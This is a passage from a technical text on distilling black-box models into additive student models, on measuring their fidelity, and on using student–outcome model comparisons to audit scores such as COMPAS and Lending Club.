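The student is wrong by 0.5 in every case, but that changes a decision only when the cut-off lies between the teacher's output and the student's. With a cut-off of 1.2, this happens in the case (0,1), where the teacher outputs 1 and the student 1.5. Agreement on decisions therefore depends heavily on how many cases lie near the cut-off. It can also be high for a useless student. If a lender's model refuses 5% of applicants, a student that never refuses anyone agrees with it 95% of the time.

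Measures based on ranking ignore the size of the errors. The student puts the four cases in the same order as the teacher, so their rank correlation is 1. That is enough if the lender only wants to know who is riskier than whom, but it doesn't check the heights of the curves.

### Fidelity and accuracy

For squared errors, a simple identity connects fidelity with accuracy. With $Y$ for the true outcome and averages taken over the test rows,

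$$E[(S-Y)^2]=E[(S-F)^2]+E[(F-Y)^2]+2E[(S-F)(F-Y)]$$

The last term is zero if the student's deviations from the teacher are unrelated to the teacher's errors. In that case the two squared errors add up.

On bicycle rentals, the predictions of Tan and colleagues' student differed from the teacher's by 0.92, while the teacher's differed from the true rentals by 0.38. If the squared errors added up, the student's error against the true rentals would be about 1.00. It was 0.98, so most of the student's error came from failing to match the teacher. Interactions were the main cause, as adding pairwise terms showed by reducing the error to 0.60.

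The results differed for the loan scores. The student's error relative to the teacher was 1.74, and the teacher's error relative to the true scores was 1.91. If these errors were uncorrelated, they would combine to 2.58, the square root of the sum of their squares. The student's error relative to the true scores was 2.35, so some of its departures from the teacher must have moved it towards the truth.

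A student can also be more faithful to its teacher but less accurate. Tan and colleagues distilled a second, much smaller network, with one hidden layer of eight units. On the loan scores, its student's error against it was 1.15, compared with 1.74 for the large network's student, because a simpler function is easier to reproduce. But the small network predicted less accurately, and its student's error against the true scores was 2.82, compared with 2.35 for the large network's student.

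Similar accuracy does not establish fidelity. A teacher and a student that are each right in 90% of cases could still disagree in 20% of them, if they make their mistakes on different cases.

### Choices that change the number

Changing the distribution of test cases can raise one measure while lowering another. Suppose the teacher and the four-case student stay the same, but 70% of the test cases are now (0,0) and 10% fall in each of the other three cells. The RMSE is still 0.5. The variance of the teacher's outputs falls from 3.5 to 2.36, so R² drops from 0.93 to 0.89. Agreement at the cut-off of 1.2 rises from 75% to 90%, because the one case on which the models disagree is now rarer.

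A lender could test a student on last year's applicants, next year's applicants, or synthetic rows that cover every combination of features. Each choice measures fidelity over a different distribution, so readers can't interpret "R² = 0.95" without knowing which one was used. In every case, the test rows must be held out from the student's training.

The output scale determines how much each error counts. If the teacher gives one patient a risk of 0.2% and another 50%, and the student gives them 1% and 60%, the error for the first patient is four times as large in log-odds (1.6 against 0.4), but the error for the second is more than ten times as large in probabilities. A student can therefore have a high R² on one scale and a mediocre one on the other.

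On the log-odds scale, the value substituted for a probability of exactly 0 or 1 can also matter a good deal. Replacing 0 with 0.001 gives a log-odds of −6.9, and replacing it with one in a million gives −13.8. In one of Selbæk and Hammer's datasets, 60% of the teacher's predictions were exactly 0 or 1. An additive reconstruction of the teacher had an R² of −2.11 there, which they attributed entirely to the replacement value. Tying that value to the number of trees in the ensemble fixed most of the problem. They did their main analysis on probabilities, and they advise anyone who uses log-odds to report how many predictions were exactly 0 or 1.

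A fidelity figure also needs a baseline. R² already compares the student with a constant prediction. A linear student is a more demanding baseline, and it shows whether the curves were needed. If a linear student has an R² of 0.90 and an additive one 0.95, the curves have removed half of the remaining squared error. Sometimes the curves make little difference. Tan and colleagues found that a sparse linear student of their pneumonia network had an AUC of 82.06 against the true outcomes, compared with 82.24 for the additive student. Those two numbers are too close to show that the bends in the pneumonia curves matter, though they might matter for particular patients.

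The other end of the scale is the additive share, the highest R² that any sum of curves could reach. The four-case student has already reached it, so better training would not help. For the product of two features with a correlation of 0.5, a student that scored 0.64 would also have reached the additive share, and its remaining error would come from the additive form rather than the fitting.

In practice the additive share is unknown. Fitting a more flexible additive student can show whether low fidelity came from overly rigid curves, and adding pairwise terms can show whether it came from interactions. Selbæk and Hammer estimated the additive share with the R² of the summed partial dependence curves, which is correct when features are independent. On their real datasets, however, 48% of the scores from other explanation methods exceeded this estimate, which was supposed to be their maximum.

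### Additive students against other global explanations

Tan and colleagues compared their students with three other ways of drawing one curve per feature, using the networks with two hidden layers of 512 units as teachers. The first method was partial dependence. The second averaged the SHAP values of all training cases that share a feature value. The third multiplied each feature's value by the slope of the network's output with respect to that feature, then averaged the results in the same way. The table gives the RMSE against the teacher's outputs, so lower is better.

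| Explanation | Bicycle rentals | Loan scores | Magic | Pneumonia | Credit records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Student with splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The columns have different units, so they cannot be compared. The last three are in log-odds, where 0.35 means that the student's odds typically differ from the teacher's by a factor of about 1.4. On the Magic telescope data the factor is about 6, so the student is a poor guide to individual predictions even though it has the best score in that column.

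The comparison favours the students because they are trained to minimise the same error that the table reports, while the other methods have different aims. The students' lower error is therefore expected, but the table shows how large the difference is. On the credit records, where Tan and colleagues report that many of the curves are almost straight lines, the choice of method hardly matters. On the loan scores, the alternatives have two to three and a half times the students' error. Partial dependence and averaged SHAP values estimate the same curves as a student when features are independent, so correlated features are a likely reason for the gap. Tan and colleagues also observed that the partial dependence curves were much too smooth.

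The weakness of averaged SHAP values is not evidence against SHAP as a local method. Individual SHAP values add up to the teacher's output, and on bicycle rentals their sum predicted the true counts with an error of 0.37, about the same as the teacher's. When Tan and colleagues averaged the values into curves, the error was 1.02. Averaging removes the part of a feature's effect that depends on the other features.

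The gradient explanation of the small network on the Magic data shows why the choice of measure matters. Its RMSE was 35.4, against about 1.1 for the students. Nearly all the individual gradients lay between −5.6 and 6, but 16 were above 1,000 or below −1,000, and these produced absurd predictions for several cases. The explanation's AUC against the true outcomes did not reveal the problem, because AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked. It was 84.5, close to the 85.1 of partial dependence.

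Dropping the additive form sometimes helps. A distilled decision tree had an error of 0.60 against the true bicycle rentals, the same as the student with pairwise terms and far below the plain additive student's 0.98. On pneumonia, the tree had an AUC of 79.38, worse than even the sparse linear student. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of how well each form reproduces the network.

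### Rebuilding a teacher from its explanation

In September 2026 Selbæk and Hammer published a broader comparison, based on the idea that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They read each feature's effect off the explanation, add the effects to the teacher's average output, and compute R² on rows that were not used to produce the explanation. They fit nothing to the teacher at this stage, so a second learner cannot raise an explanation's score.

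Partial dependence and accumulated local effects are already curves. SHAP and LIME give separate numbers for each case, which Selbæk and Hammer turned into curves by averaging them within 20 intervals of the feature's range. For LIME, they first had to convert each local slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's distance from its mean.

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, with between 270 and 8,192 rows. They trained random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines on 20 splits of each dataset. The table shows the average R² against these teachers. For the middle column, they multiplied each curve by a coefficient fitted to the teacher's outputs. For the last column, they shuffled the heights along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values.

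| Explanation | As given | With fitted coefficients | With shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

SHAP did better than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets. The difference between partial dependence and accumulated local effects was too small to distinguish from chance, which is a little surprising because accumulated local effects were designed for correlated features. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the correlations in real data help accumulated local effects while the interactions hurt them, but they did not test this.

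Refitting narrowed the gaps, most of all for LIME. LIME's local models shrink their slopes towards zero, so its curves have roughly the right shapes but are too flat. A reader who relied on the heights of these curves would underestimate the effects.

On five synthetic problems with independent features, however, partial dependence beat SHAP every time, by an average of 0.005, as the projection result in the previous section predicts. SHAP's lead on the real data therefore depends on correlation between features. Selbæk and Hammer also checked whether the averaging step alone could explain that lead. They averaged the teacher's raw outputs instead of SHAP values within the same intervals and got an R² of 0.781 after refitting, compared with 0.823 for SHAP.

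They attribute the advantage to the SHAP values and not to the averaging, but it depends on both. Averaging cancels the interaction shares in Shapley values only when features are independent. When features are correlated, part of those shares remains after averaging over real cases, and SHAP's lead comes from that remainder.

This comparison doesn't include a distilled student. The study includes a GAM with splines, but reports only the version trained on the true outcomes. However, a sum of refitted SHAP curves is itself an additive function, so the best possible additive student must match the teacher at least as closely as that sum does, apart from sampling error. The additive share of these teachers must therefore have averaged at least about 0.82 on the scales the study used.

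The teachers predicted the true outcomes of the classification tasks with an average AUC of 0.917, and the GAM with 0.900. The summed SHAP curves reached 0.895, partial dependence 0.890, and a plain linear model 0.883. Accumulated local effects (0.870) and LIME (0.845) scored below the linear model. The SHAP curves' AUC was only 0.022 lower than the teachers', even though the curves left a fifth of the variance in the teachers' outputs unexplained, so judging an explanation by its accuracy can hide a sizeable loss of fidelity.

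Partial dependence may have scored as well as it did on average partly because Selbæk and Hammer excluded the Magic telescope data. They dropped it because, for one support vector machine, the summed partial dependence curves were so much worse than a constant that they dominated every average. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. Partial dependence also did badly on Magic in Tan and colleagues' comparison.

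### Quality scores that miss a damaged explanation

Researchers often judge explanations with scores that examine the contributions directly, without rebuilding any predictions. Selbæk and Hammer tested five such scores and their own R² by deliberately damaging explanations. They shuffled the curves or added increasing amounts of noise to them, then counted how often each score was better for the intact version, which would happen half the time by chance.

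Three scores did well. Faithfulness correlation, which replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the output changes as the contributions imply, was right 98.0% of the time. R² was right 96.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, was right 95.8% of the time.

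The other three had serious failures. Infidelity compares the effects of small random changes to the input with the effects the contributions predict. It detected heavy noise but scored the shuffled explanation better than the intact one in about two thirds of comparisons, apparently because it depends mostly on the sizes of the contributions. Complexity and sparseness both give better scores to explanations that concentrate on few features, and overall they scored the damaged version better about two thirds of the time. Noise tends to inflate the contribution of one random feature, which makes an explanation look more focused.

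The test may favour scores that work directly on curves, such as R², because Selbæk and Hammer damaged the curves themselves. But that would not justify rating shuffled curves above intact ones. A short, tidy explanation may be easier to read, but that isn't evidence that it matches the teacher.

### What an average hides

Suppose a student's log-odds differ from the black box's by 0.1 for 98% of a lender's applicants and by 2 for the remaining 2%. Its RMSE is 0.30, the same as for a student that is off by 0.30 for everyone. The first student matches the black box closely for most applicants but is badly wrong about a few, perhaps the self-employed or people with no credit history.

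Even for the four-case student, a high overall R² hides a poor fit in one subgroup. The student's R² is 0.93 overall and 0.89 among cases with $x_1=1$, where the teacher outputs 2 and 5. Among cases with $x_1=0$, the teacher outputs 0 and 1 but the student outputs −0.5 and 1.5, doubling the effect of $x_2$. Its R² for those cases is exactly 0, so it fits them no better than a constant prediction of 0.5.

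A high average R² can also hide errors that matter in practice. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) had a language model write surrogates for 32 clinical models. On test inputs, the surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate made by an analyst. The match was worst for neural networks, although the researchers had expected it to be worst for tree models. Every model's mean R² was at least 0.923, but for the neural networks the average difference in log-odds was 0.27. A difference of that size turns a risk of 10% into 12.7% or 7.8%, which could matter if a treatment guideline has a threshold at 10%.

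*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting coverage, the fraction of test cases with an acceptable local fit, and flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. Both are easy with a distilled student, because the analyst can compute the difference between its prediction and the teacher's on every test row. Plotting that difference against each feature, or fitting a small decision tree to it, shows where the student approximates the teacher poorly. The acceptable difference depends on the use. A lender might tolerate 0.3 in log-odds far from the cut-off but almost none near it.

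### Gaps between groups of people

If a student disagrees with its teacher mainly on one group of people, that group gets worse explanations. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this for four kinds of explanation, including distilled GAMs and decision trees. They calculated how often student and teacher made the same decision, and how far this rate for the worst-served group fell below the average over everyone. The table gives this shortfall in percentage points for neural network teachers.

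| Prediction | Groups | GAM student | Tree student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Most of the gaps are small, but the bar exam gap is very large. That test set had only about 2,000 people in five unequal groups, so the figures for the smallest groups may be imprecise. A group with many members near the cut-off will also show more disagreement, even if the student's scores are equally close for everyone. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest.

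When the teacher was a logistic regression, the GAM's shortfall was 0.9 points on the bar exam data and 0.5 or less on the other datasets. A logistic regression is additive in log-odds, so a GAM can reproduce it for every group. The large gap appeared only with a teacher that can contain interactions.

These gaps matter most to an auditor who wants to judge a teacher's fairness from its student. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the student misstates the difference between two groups' average outputs by exactly the difference between its average errors for those groups. For example, if a lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the student approves 55% of men and 50% of women, the student's average errors are −5 and +10 points. The teacher's approval rates differ by 20 points and the student's by 5, so the student understates the difference by 15 points. On the bar exam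 data, the GAM's average errors differed by 3.9 points between a typical pair of groups.

The errors in this theorem are signed, so they can cancel. A student model may predict too high for many women and too low for many others, and still get the average for women right. An auditor therefore needs both the average error, to judge fairness, and the rate of agreement, to judge whether individual explanations can be trusted.

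By the projection property from the previous section, a student's errors average zero at every value of every feature it includes. If an auditor gives the student a curve for sex, its average score should match the teacher's among women and among men, apart from smoothing and sampling error. Balagopalan and colleagues kept group membership out of training, so their students had no such guarantee. The guarantee covers only average scores, not decisions. Including sex also has a drawback when the teacher never sees it, because the student's curve for sex may then stand in for something else that the teacher does use.

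Other remedies had mixed results. Giving each group equal weight when training tree students did not consistently reduce the gaps. Training the bar exam network to treat the groups more equally cut the GAM's average gap in agreement between groups from 7.3 to 1.5 points. An auditor can't use that remedy, since it changes the model under audit. It also made the network less useful. When Balagopalan and colleagues pushed it close to full parity, the network predicted that over 99% of students would pass.

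### Matching outputs with different variables

A student that matches its teacher for every group may still compute its outputs differently. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, tested for this by comparing 12 ways of simplifying a random forest. They measured how closely each simpler model matched the forest's predictions and, separately, its choice of variables. The study used 67 real datasets and 11 simulations in which the relevant variables were known.

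None of the 12 methods was a GAM with curves. The most similar was a linear model trained on the forest's predictions. SLIM, which splits the data with a small tree and fits a separate additive model in each part, resembles the regional models of the previous section. It was closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 regression datasets. The linear model beat SLIM on only three, but it was among the best three methods on 14, so a single linear model approximated many of these forests fairly well. On the 39 classification datasets, inTrees, which builds a short list of rules from the forest's branches, had the best average rank.

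The ranking changed when Mairhöfer and colleagues compared which variables the models used. In simulations with linear effects, the linear model matched the forest's predictions well, but the variables it used were not much like the forest's. In another simulation with eight relevant and 92 irrelevant variables, the linear model used all eight relevant variables and about 22 irrelevant ones. Node harvest, a method that averages overlapping rules, used seven relevant variables and no irrelevant ones. On the real data, the single tree most typical of the forest came closest to the forest's choice of variables, but on regression tasks its predictions were comparatively far from the forest's.

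A mismatch in variables is not always a fault. Forests consider only a random subset of the variables at each split, so they often split on some that hardly affect the final output, and a student that leaves those out may be the better explanation. The rankings are also less certain because some results are missing. For example, node harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 regression datasets. Still, Mairhöfer and colleagues' main conclusion, that agreement in predictions is not enough to explain a forest, also holds for additive students.

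In an extreme case from the previous section, the best additive student had an R² of 0.81 although it used only a feature that the teacher ignored. That feature equalled the product of the two features the teacher used in 95% of rows. If it did so in 99.5% of rows, the R² would be 0.98, but the student would still rely entirely on a feature that has no effect on the teacher's output.

High fidelity on new cases justifies using the student to predict the teacher's outputs for similar cases, and using its curves to describe how those outputs vary. It doesn't show that the teacher is right, that the student matches it on unusual cases, or that the teacher responds to the features with the steepest curves. An analyst who can query the teacher can test whether it responds to a feature by changing that feature in a sample of real rows and checking whether the teacher's output changes as the student's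 curve predicts.

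## Separating what the teacher learned from what is in the data

A faithful student's curves often look like facts about the world. If a lender's model has learned that default risk falls with income, the student's income curve will fall, and so would a curve fitted directly to the loan records. A sudden jump in the student's curve at an income of 50,000 is hard to interpret because default risk may really jump there, the teacher may have learned something false, or the student may be approximating an interaction that a sum of curves cannot express.

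To separate what the teacher learned from what is in the data, an analyst can train an outcome model, a second additive model of the same class fitted to the same rows and features but with the true outcomes as targets. A jump in both the student's and the outcome model's curves suggests that the teacher learned a pattern in the data. A jump only in the student's curve suggests that the pattern comes from the teacher, and a jump only in the outcome model's curve suggests that the teacher missed a pattern this class of model can represent. Tan and colleagues note that additive models suit this comparison because an analyst can subtract one curve from another, whereas there is no obvious way to compare two decision trees or two neural networks.

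### Tests with known answers

Tan and colleagues tried the control on $F_1$, the additive part of the formula in their interaction test. Some of its curves are smooth, such as $x_2^3$, and others have a sharp point at zero, such as $\sqrt{2|x_7|}$. The values of $F_1$ range from about −6.6 to 8.7. They simulated 50,000 samples and trained three models on them: an additive model, a neural network with two layers of 512 units, and a neural network with one layer of eight units. They then distilled each network into an additive student. The table gives the typical error of each model against the true values.

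| Model | Its own error | Its student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model trained on the true values | 0.02 | – |
| Large network | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Small network | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row is the control. An additive model can represent this function almost perfectly, so the students' larger errors must come from the networks, not from the students' additive form. The curves are consistent with this. The large network's student follows the true curves but misses some of their more complex parts, while the small network's student is much further from them. Partial dependence curves gave the same errors as the students.

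The large network's student is slightly more accurate than its teacher. Networks combine all their features in every layer, which introduces interactions that $F_1$ doesn't have, and the student drops them. By the projection property of additive students, the network's squared error should then equal the student's squared error plus the squared distance between the two. In an earlier version of the work by Tan and colleagues, that distance was typically 0.08. With errors of 0.12 for the student and 0.14 for the network, the sum holds approximately ($0.08^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.14^2$). The student therefore reproduces the additive part of the network's mistakes and loses the rest.

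In the same version, Tan and colleagues used the curves to predict where the networks would go wrong. For the large network, they picked cases where its curves differed from the true ones, for example with $x_6$ at 0.3 and $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_7$ at zero. Its error there was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall. For the small network, they picked cases where the curves agreed with the true ones, and its error was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall. The differences are small, but both are in the predicted direction.

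A test on the pneumonia data instead keeps the patients the same and changes only the teacher. Medical experts had divided measurements such as respiration rate and the pressure of oxygen in the blood into a few bins. Tan and colleagues trained one network on the original measurements and another on the bins, and gave the students of both networks only the original measurements. The curves distilled from the second network showed the experts' bins, although its students were never given them. Since the patients were the same, the bins can only have come from the network.

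They also distilled a network repeatedly as it trained on a medical dataset and went from underfitting to overfitting. The main change was that the network's log-odds grew larger than the data justified, although they had expected the curves to become bumpier. A tall curve can therefore reflect an overconfident teacher rather than a strong effect, and comparing its height with that of the outcome model's curve would distinguish the two.

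An analyst who can query the teacher can check more directly whether a curve describes it. For a network trained on credit records, the curves for 15 of 16 features had the upward or downward trend that lending rules prescribe. The curve for the remaining feature, the number of months since the applicant last opened an account, rose when it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues then changed that feature in the real records and fed them back to the network, and the output rose for 70% of them. The curve therefore matches the network's behaviour for most applicants. An outcome model trained on the same records could help to show whether the applicants' actual outcomes follow the same pattern.

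### Comparing a student with an outcome model

An auditor of a proprietary score usually can't run such queries, and may have only a table of past cases with the vendor's scores, the outcomes, and some of the features. Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare for this situation. They also allow for the possibility that the table isn't the vendor's training data and that it lacks features the model uses.

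The first step is to put the scores on a scale that is linear in the log-odds of the outcome. The Chicago police had a score from 0 to 500 for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. Below 350 the observed risk hardly changes with the score, and above that it climbs steeply. The vendor may have stretched the scale to separate high-risk people, or the population may have changed since training. Tan and colleagues assume that a higher score should mean a higher risk, and fit a rising curve to convert the Chicago and Lending Club scores. COMPAS and a stop-and-frisk score were already close to linear.

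This step uses the true outcomes, so it slightly blurs the separation the method is meant to achieve. It can't create an effect for one feature, because two people with the same score always get the same converted score. But if a vendor's score exaggerates risk for everyone at the top of the scale, the conversion removes the exaggeration before the comparison.

Next, the auditor trains the student on the converted scores and the outcome model on the outcomes, using the same rows and the same class of model. For feature $i$, let $s_i$ be the student's curve and $o_i$ the outcome model's. Where $s_i-o_i$ is positive, the score assigns more risk to that value of the feature than the outcomes do. A 95% confidence interval for the difference is

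$$(s_i-o_i)\pm1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_i)+\mathrm{Var}(o_i)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,o_i)}$$

Training both models on the same rows can give their estimates a positive covariance, which narrows the interval for the difference between them. Suppose that at age 40 the student's contribution is 0.5 and the outcome model's is 0.2, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.15. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for the difference would be 0.3 ± 0.35, which includes zero. If an unusual sample tends to push both curves the same way, with a covariance of 0.01, the interval shrinks to 0.3 ± 0.22 and excludes zero.

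To estimate these variances, Tan and colleagues hold out 15% of the rows, split the rest into training and validation sets several times, and average the resulting curves. They repeat this with different held-out rows and measure how much the averages vary. The estimate tends to be too large, which makes false alarms less likely. However, each interval applies to a single value of the feature, so an auditor who scans an age curve from 18 to 80 looks at 63 intervals, and a few may exclude zero by chance.

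The last step tests for missing features. Suppose a score uses drug history, which the audit data lack. For people with a long drug history, the student will then predict too low a score and the outcome model will predict too low a risk of reoffending, so the two models' errors will be correlated. Tan and colleagues calculate this correlation and treat an interval clearly above zero as evidence that an important feature is missing.

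This test can detect a feature only if the feature both influences the score and predicts the outcome. If a vendor's model relies on something irrelevant to the outcome, which an auditor would want to know, the test can miss it. The test can also give a false alarm, because the two additive models' errors may be correlated when neither model can express an interaction that is present in both the score and the outcomes.

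### Two scores with known workings

Sharad Goel and colleagues proposed a simple score for judging whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points if the officer saw a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the person's clothing. Tan and colleagues applied it to 126,457 stops from 2012, with 40 features each, and trained a student model on the scores. The student recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features zero. This was an easy test because the score is itself a sum and the data contained every feature it uses.

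For the Chicago score, the police released 16 features and said that their model used only eight. Tan and colleagues gave the student all 16, and it learned substantial curves for those eight and flat curves for the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model's curves for those other features were not flat, so the data contained a signal that an additive model could find. The student didn't show this signal because the score didn't use it. If the police's account of their model is right, this is the clearest evidence from a real score that a student's curves can describe the teacher rather than the data.

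It also shows that a student doesn't always learn a false curve for a feature that the teacher ignores. The student described earlier learned one because it had no other way to reproduce an interaction. Here, plain curves for the eight features were nearly enough. The student's typical error was 17.2 points on the 500-point scale, and adding pairwise terms reduced it only to 16.5. A random forest's error was 14.0, so the score contains some interactions that the additive students missed.

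Tan and colleagues deliberately include race and sex in the student even when the teacher excludes them. They argue that removing race from a model's inputs does not remove bias, because the model can learn it through correlated features such as income. They expect the student's race curve to reveal such a bias, but whether it does depends on which other features the student has. Suppose a score gives two points to anyone with a low income and never uses race. If 60% of one group and 20% of another have low incomes, their average scores are 1.2 and 0.4. A student that has both race and income reproduces the score from income alone, so its race curve is flat, while a student that has only race learns a gap of 0.8 between the groups.

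Both students describe the same score accurately. A flat race curve shows that the score doesn't differ by race among people who are alike on the other features. The score may still be much higher on average for one racial group because the groups differ on other features that the student includes. To check for this in the Chicago score, an auditor would have to compare the groups' average scores directly.

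### Lending Club

For the other two scores, Tan and colleagues did not know which features the vendor used. The Lending Club audit covered loans issued between 2007 and 2011 that had since matured, so it was known which borrowers had defaulted. Correlated errors gave no sign of a missing feature. The score runs from 2 to 36, and the student's typical error was 3.27 for a linear model, 2.60 for single-feature curves, 2.52 with pairwise terms and 2.48 for a random forest. The additive student was nearly as faithful as the much more flexible random forest.

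The most interesting difference was in the pairwise term for home ownership and year of issue. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime mortgage crisis, than for later ones. The student showed a similar pattern with a much smaller range. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club updated its model cautiously, with a delay.

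The outcome model, though, was trained on defaults that happened after Lending Club had scored the loans. Even a lender that updated its model every day could not have known in 2007 how that year's mortgage holders would fare. The comparison shows that the score underestimated the effect of the crisis, but it can't show whether the lender was slow to react.

### COMPAS

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request for its 2016 investigation, which concluded that the COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants. The table summarises how Tan and colleagues' student differed from their outcome model.

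| Feature | Student compared with outcome model |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | Similar over most of the range |
| Age | Similar from 20 to 70, lower risk at 18 and 19, different above 70 |
| Race | Higher risk for Black defendants, lower for white defendants |
| Sex | Higher risk for women, lower for men |

This appears to show that COMPAS treats prior offences correctly, is too lenient on teenagers, and is too harsh on women and Black defendants. That reading depends on several premises, some much weaker than others.

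One assumption is that the student reproduces COMPAS closely enough for its curves to be informative about COMPAS. Its typical error was 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 10. If all ten scores were equally common, always predicting the average would give an error of 2.87, and the student would account for only about half of the variation. Other models had similar errors (2.11 for a linear model, 2.00 for an additive model with pairwise terms and 2.02 for a random forest), so the additive form is not the main problem.

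The number of cases, fewer than 7,000, does not explain the error either. When Tan and colleagues added about 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes, the error fell only from 2.0 to 1.98. When they trained on just 1,000 people, it rose only to 2.1. The most likely explanation is that COMPAS uses information that the data lack. The missing-feature test supports this, with a correlation between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, while the intervals for the other three scores never went above 0.03. Even a correlation of 0.1 can indicate that an important feature is missing, because whether a given person reoffends is hard to predict from any features, and that noise keeps the correlation low.

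Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, show how much of COMPAS's input is missing from public records. According to the vendor's documentation, COMPAS combines the defendant's age and age at first arrest with several subscales, each built from questionnaire items. The table shows how many of those items Rudin et al. could compute from the records.

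| Subscale | Items available | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |
| Vocational and educational | 0 of 12 | General and violent |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |

For the general score, that is 4 items out of 26. (Critics have often said that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. equivant, the vendor, in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, objected that most of the 137 questionnaire items are not predictors in the risk score.)

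The missing inputs would only add noise if they were unrelated to the recorded features, but they concern jobs, schooling and drug use, which are likely to differ by race and age. The student can therefore use race and age as substitutes for them, as the student without income did in the earlier example. Rudin and colleagues make this objection to Tan and colleagues' work. They think an additive model was probably the right form for COMPAS, but call the analysis invalid because so many features are unmeasured.

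The outcome model is only a partial defence, because it lacks the same items as the student. Suppose one missing item, trouble finding work, is on average 0.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar records. If COMPAS adds 0.8 to its score per point and the item's real effect on reoffending is 0.3 on the same scale, the student will show a racial gap of 0.40 and the outcome model one of about 0.15, even though race has no direct effect on the score or on reoffending. The difference of 0.25 does reflect how COMPAS works, since the score overweights an item on which the groups differ, but it is not evidence that COMPAS uses race.

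The comparison also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, but someone who reoffends and isn't caught is recorded as not having reoffended. Tan and colleagues note that past discrimination against African Americans may have biased the outcomes. If the police are more likely to catch Black offenders, the outcome model overstates their risk, and the true gap between COMPAS and actual offending is larger than the curves show. This problem therefore doesn't undermine the finding on race, but it does mean that the size of the difference can't be taken literally.

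Biased outcomes can also hide a fault completely. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) examines a commercial score for choosing patients who need extra care. The score was based on healthcare costs, which understated the needs of Black patients. An outcome model trained on costs could match such a score for both Black patients and other patients. An auditor has to compare the score with illness instead to expose the problem.

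The findings on age and sex also rest on small groups. Only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20, 0.5% (fewer than 35 people) were over 70, and 19% were women. Tan and colleagues suggest several reasons why COMPAS might differ from the outcomes for the youngest defendants. In the outcomes, very young age interacted strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay in jail. If COMPAS can't represent those interactions, it may have to lower the scores of all young defendants to avoid overrating some of them. For the oldest defendants, the vendor may have kept the score simple because data were scarce. Tan and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses to check.

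### A rival reconstruction

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the effect of age without distortion from missing features. They started from the documentation, which implies that a person's raw score is the sum of an age term, a term for age at first arrest and the subscale terms. They assumed that the subscale terms can raise the score but not lower it. Among people of a given age, the lowest score should then belong to someone first arrested at that age with nothing on any subscale. Plotting raw scores against age and tracing the lower edge of the points should therefore reveal the age term, whatever the other items contain.

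The documentation gives a formula in which age has a fixed weight, so the edge should be a straight line, but it is bent. For the general score, the edge falls by 0.056 per year up to age 33, by 0.033 per year from then to about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. For the violent score, it falls by 0.205 per year up to about 22 and much more slowly afterwards. Rudin and colleagues conclude that the documentation is wrong or misleading, and that ProPublica's analysis, which sorted people into three broad age groups, misrepresented how COMPAS uses age.

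These curves conflict with that of Tan and colleagues' student model. In the reconstruction, the age term is highest for the youngest defendants, whereas the student assigned low risk to those aged 18 and 19. Both could be correct, because they estimate different things. The lower edge estimates what age itself adds to the score. The student estimates how scores vary with age among people with similar public records, so its curve would dip if 18-year-olds tend to score low on the missing items. If the assumptions behind the lower edge are right, the student's curve would have misled a reader who wanted to know how COMPAS uses age.

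To study race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age term from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race as an input. The table gives the typical errors for the general score.

| Method | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

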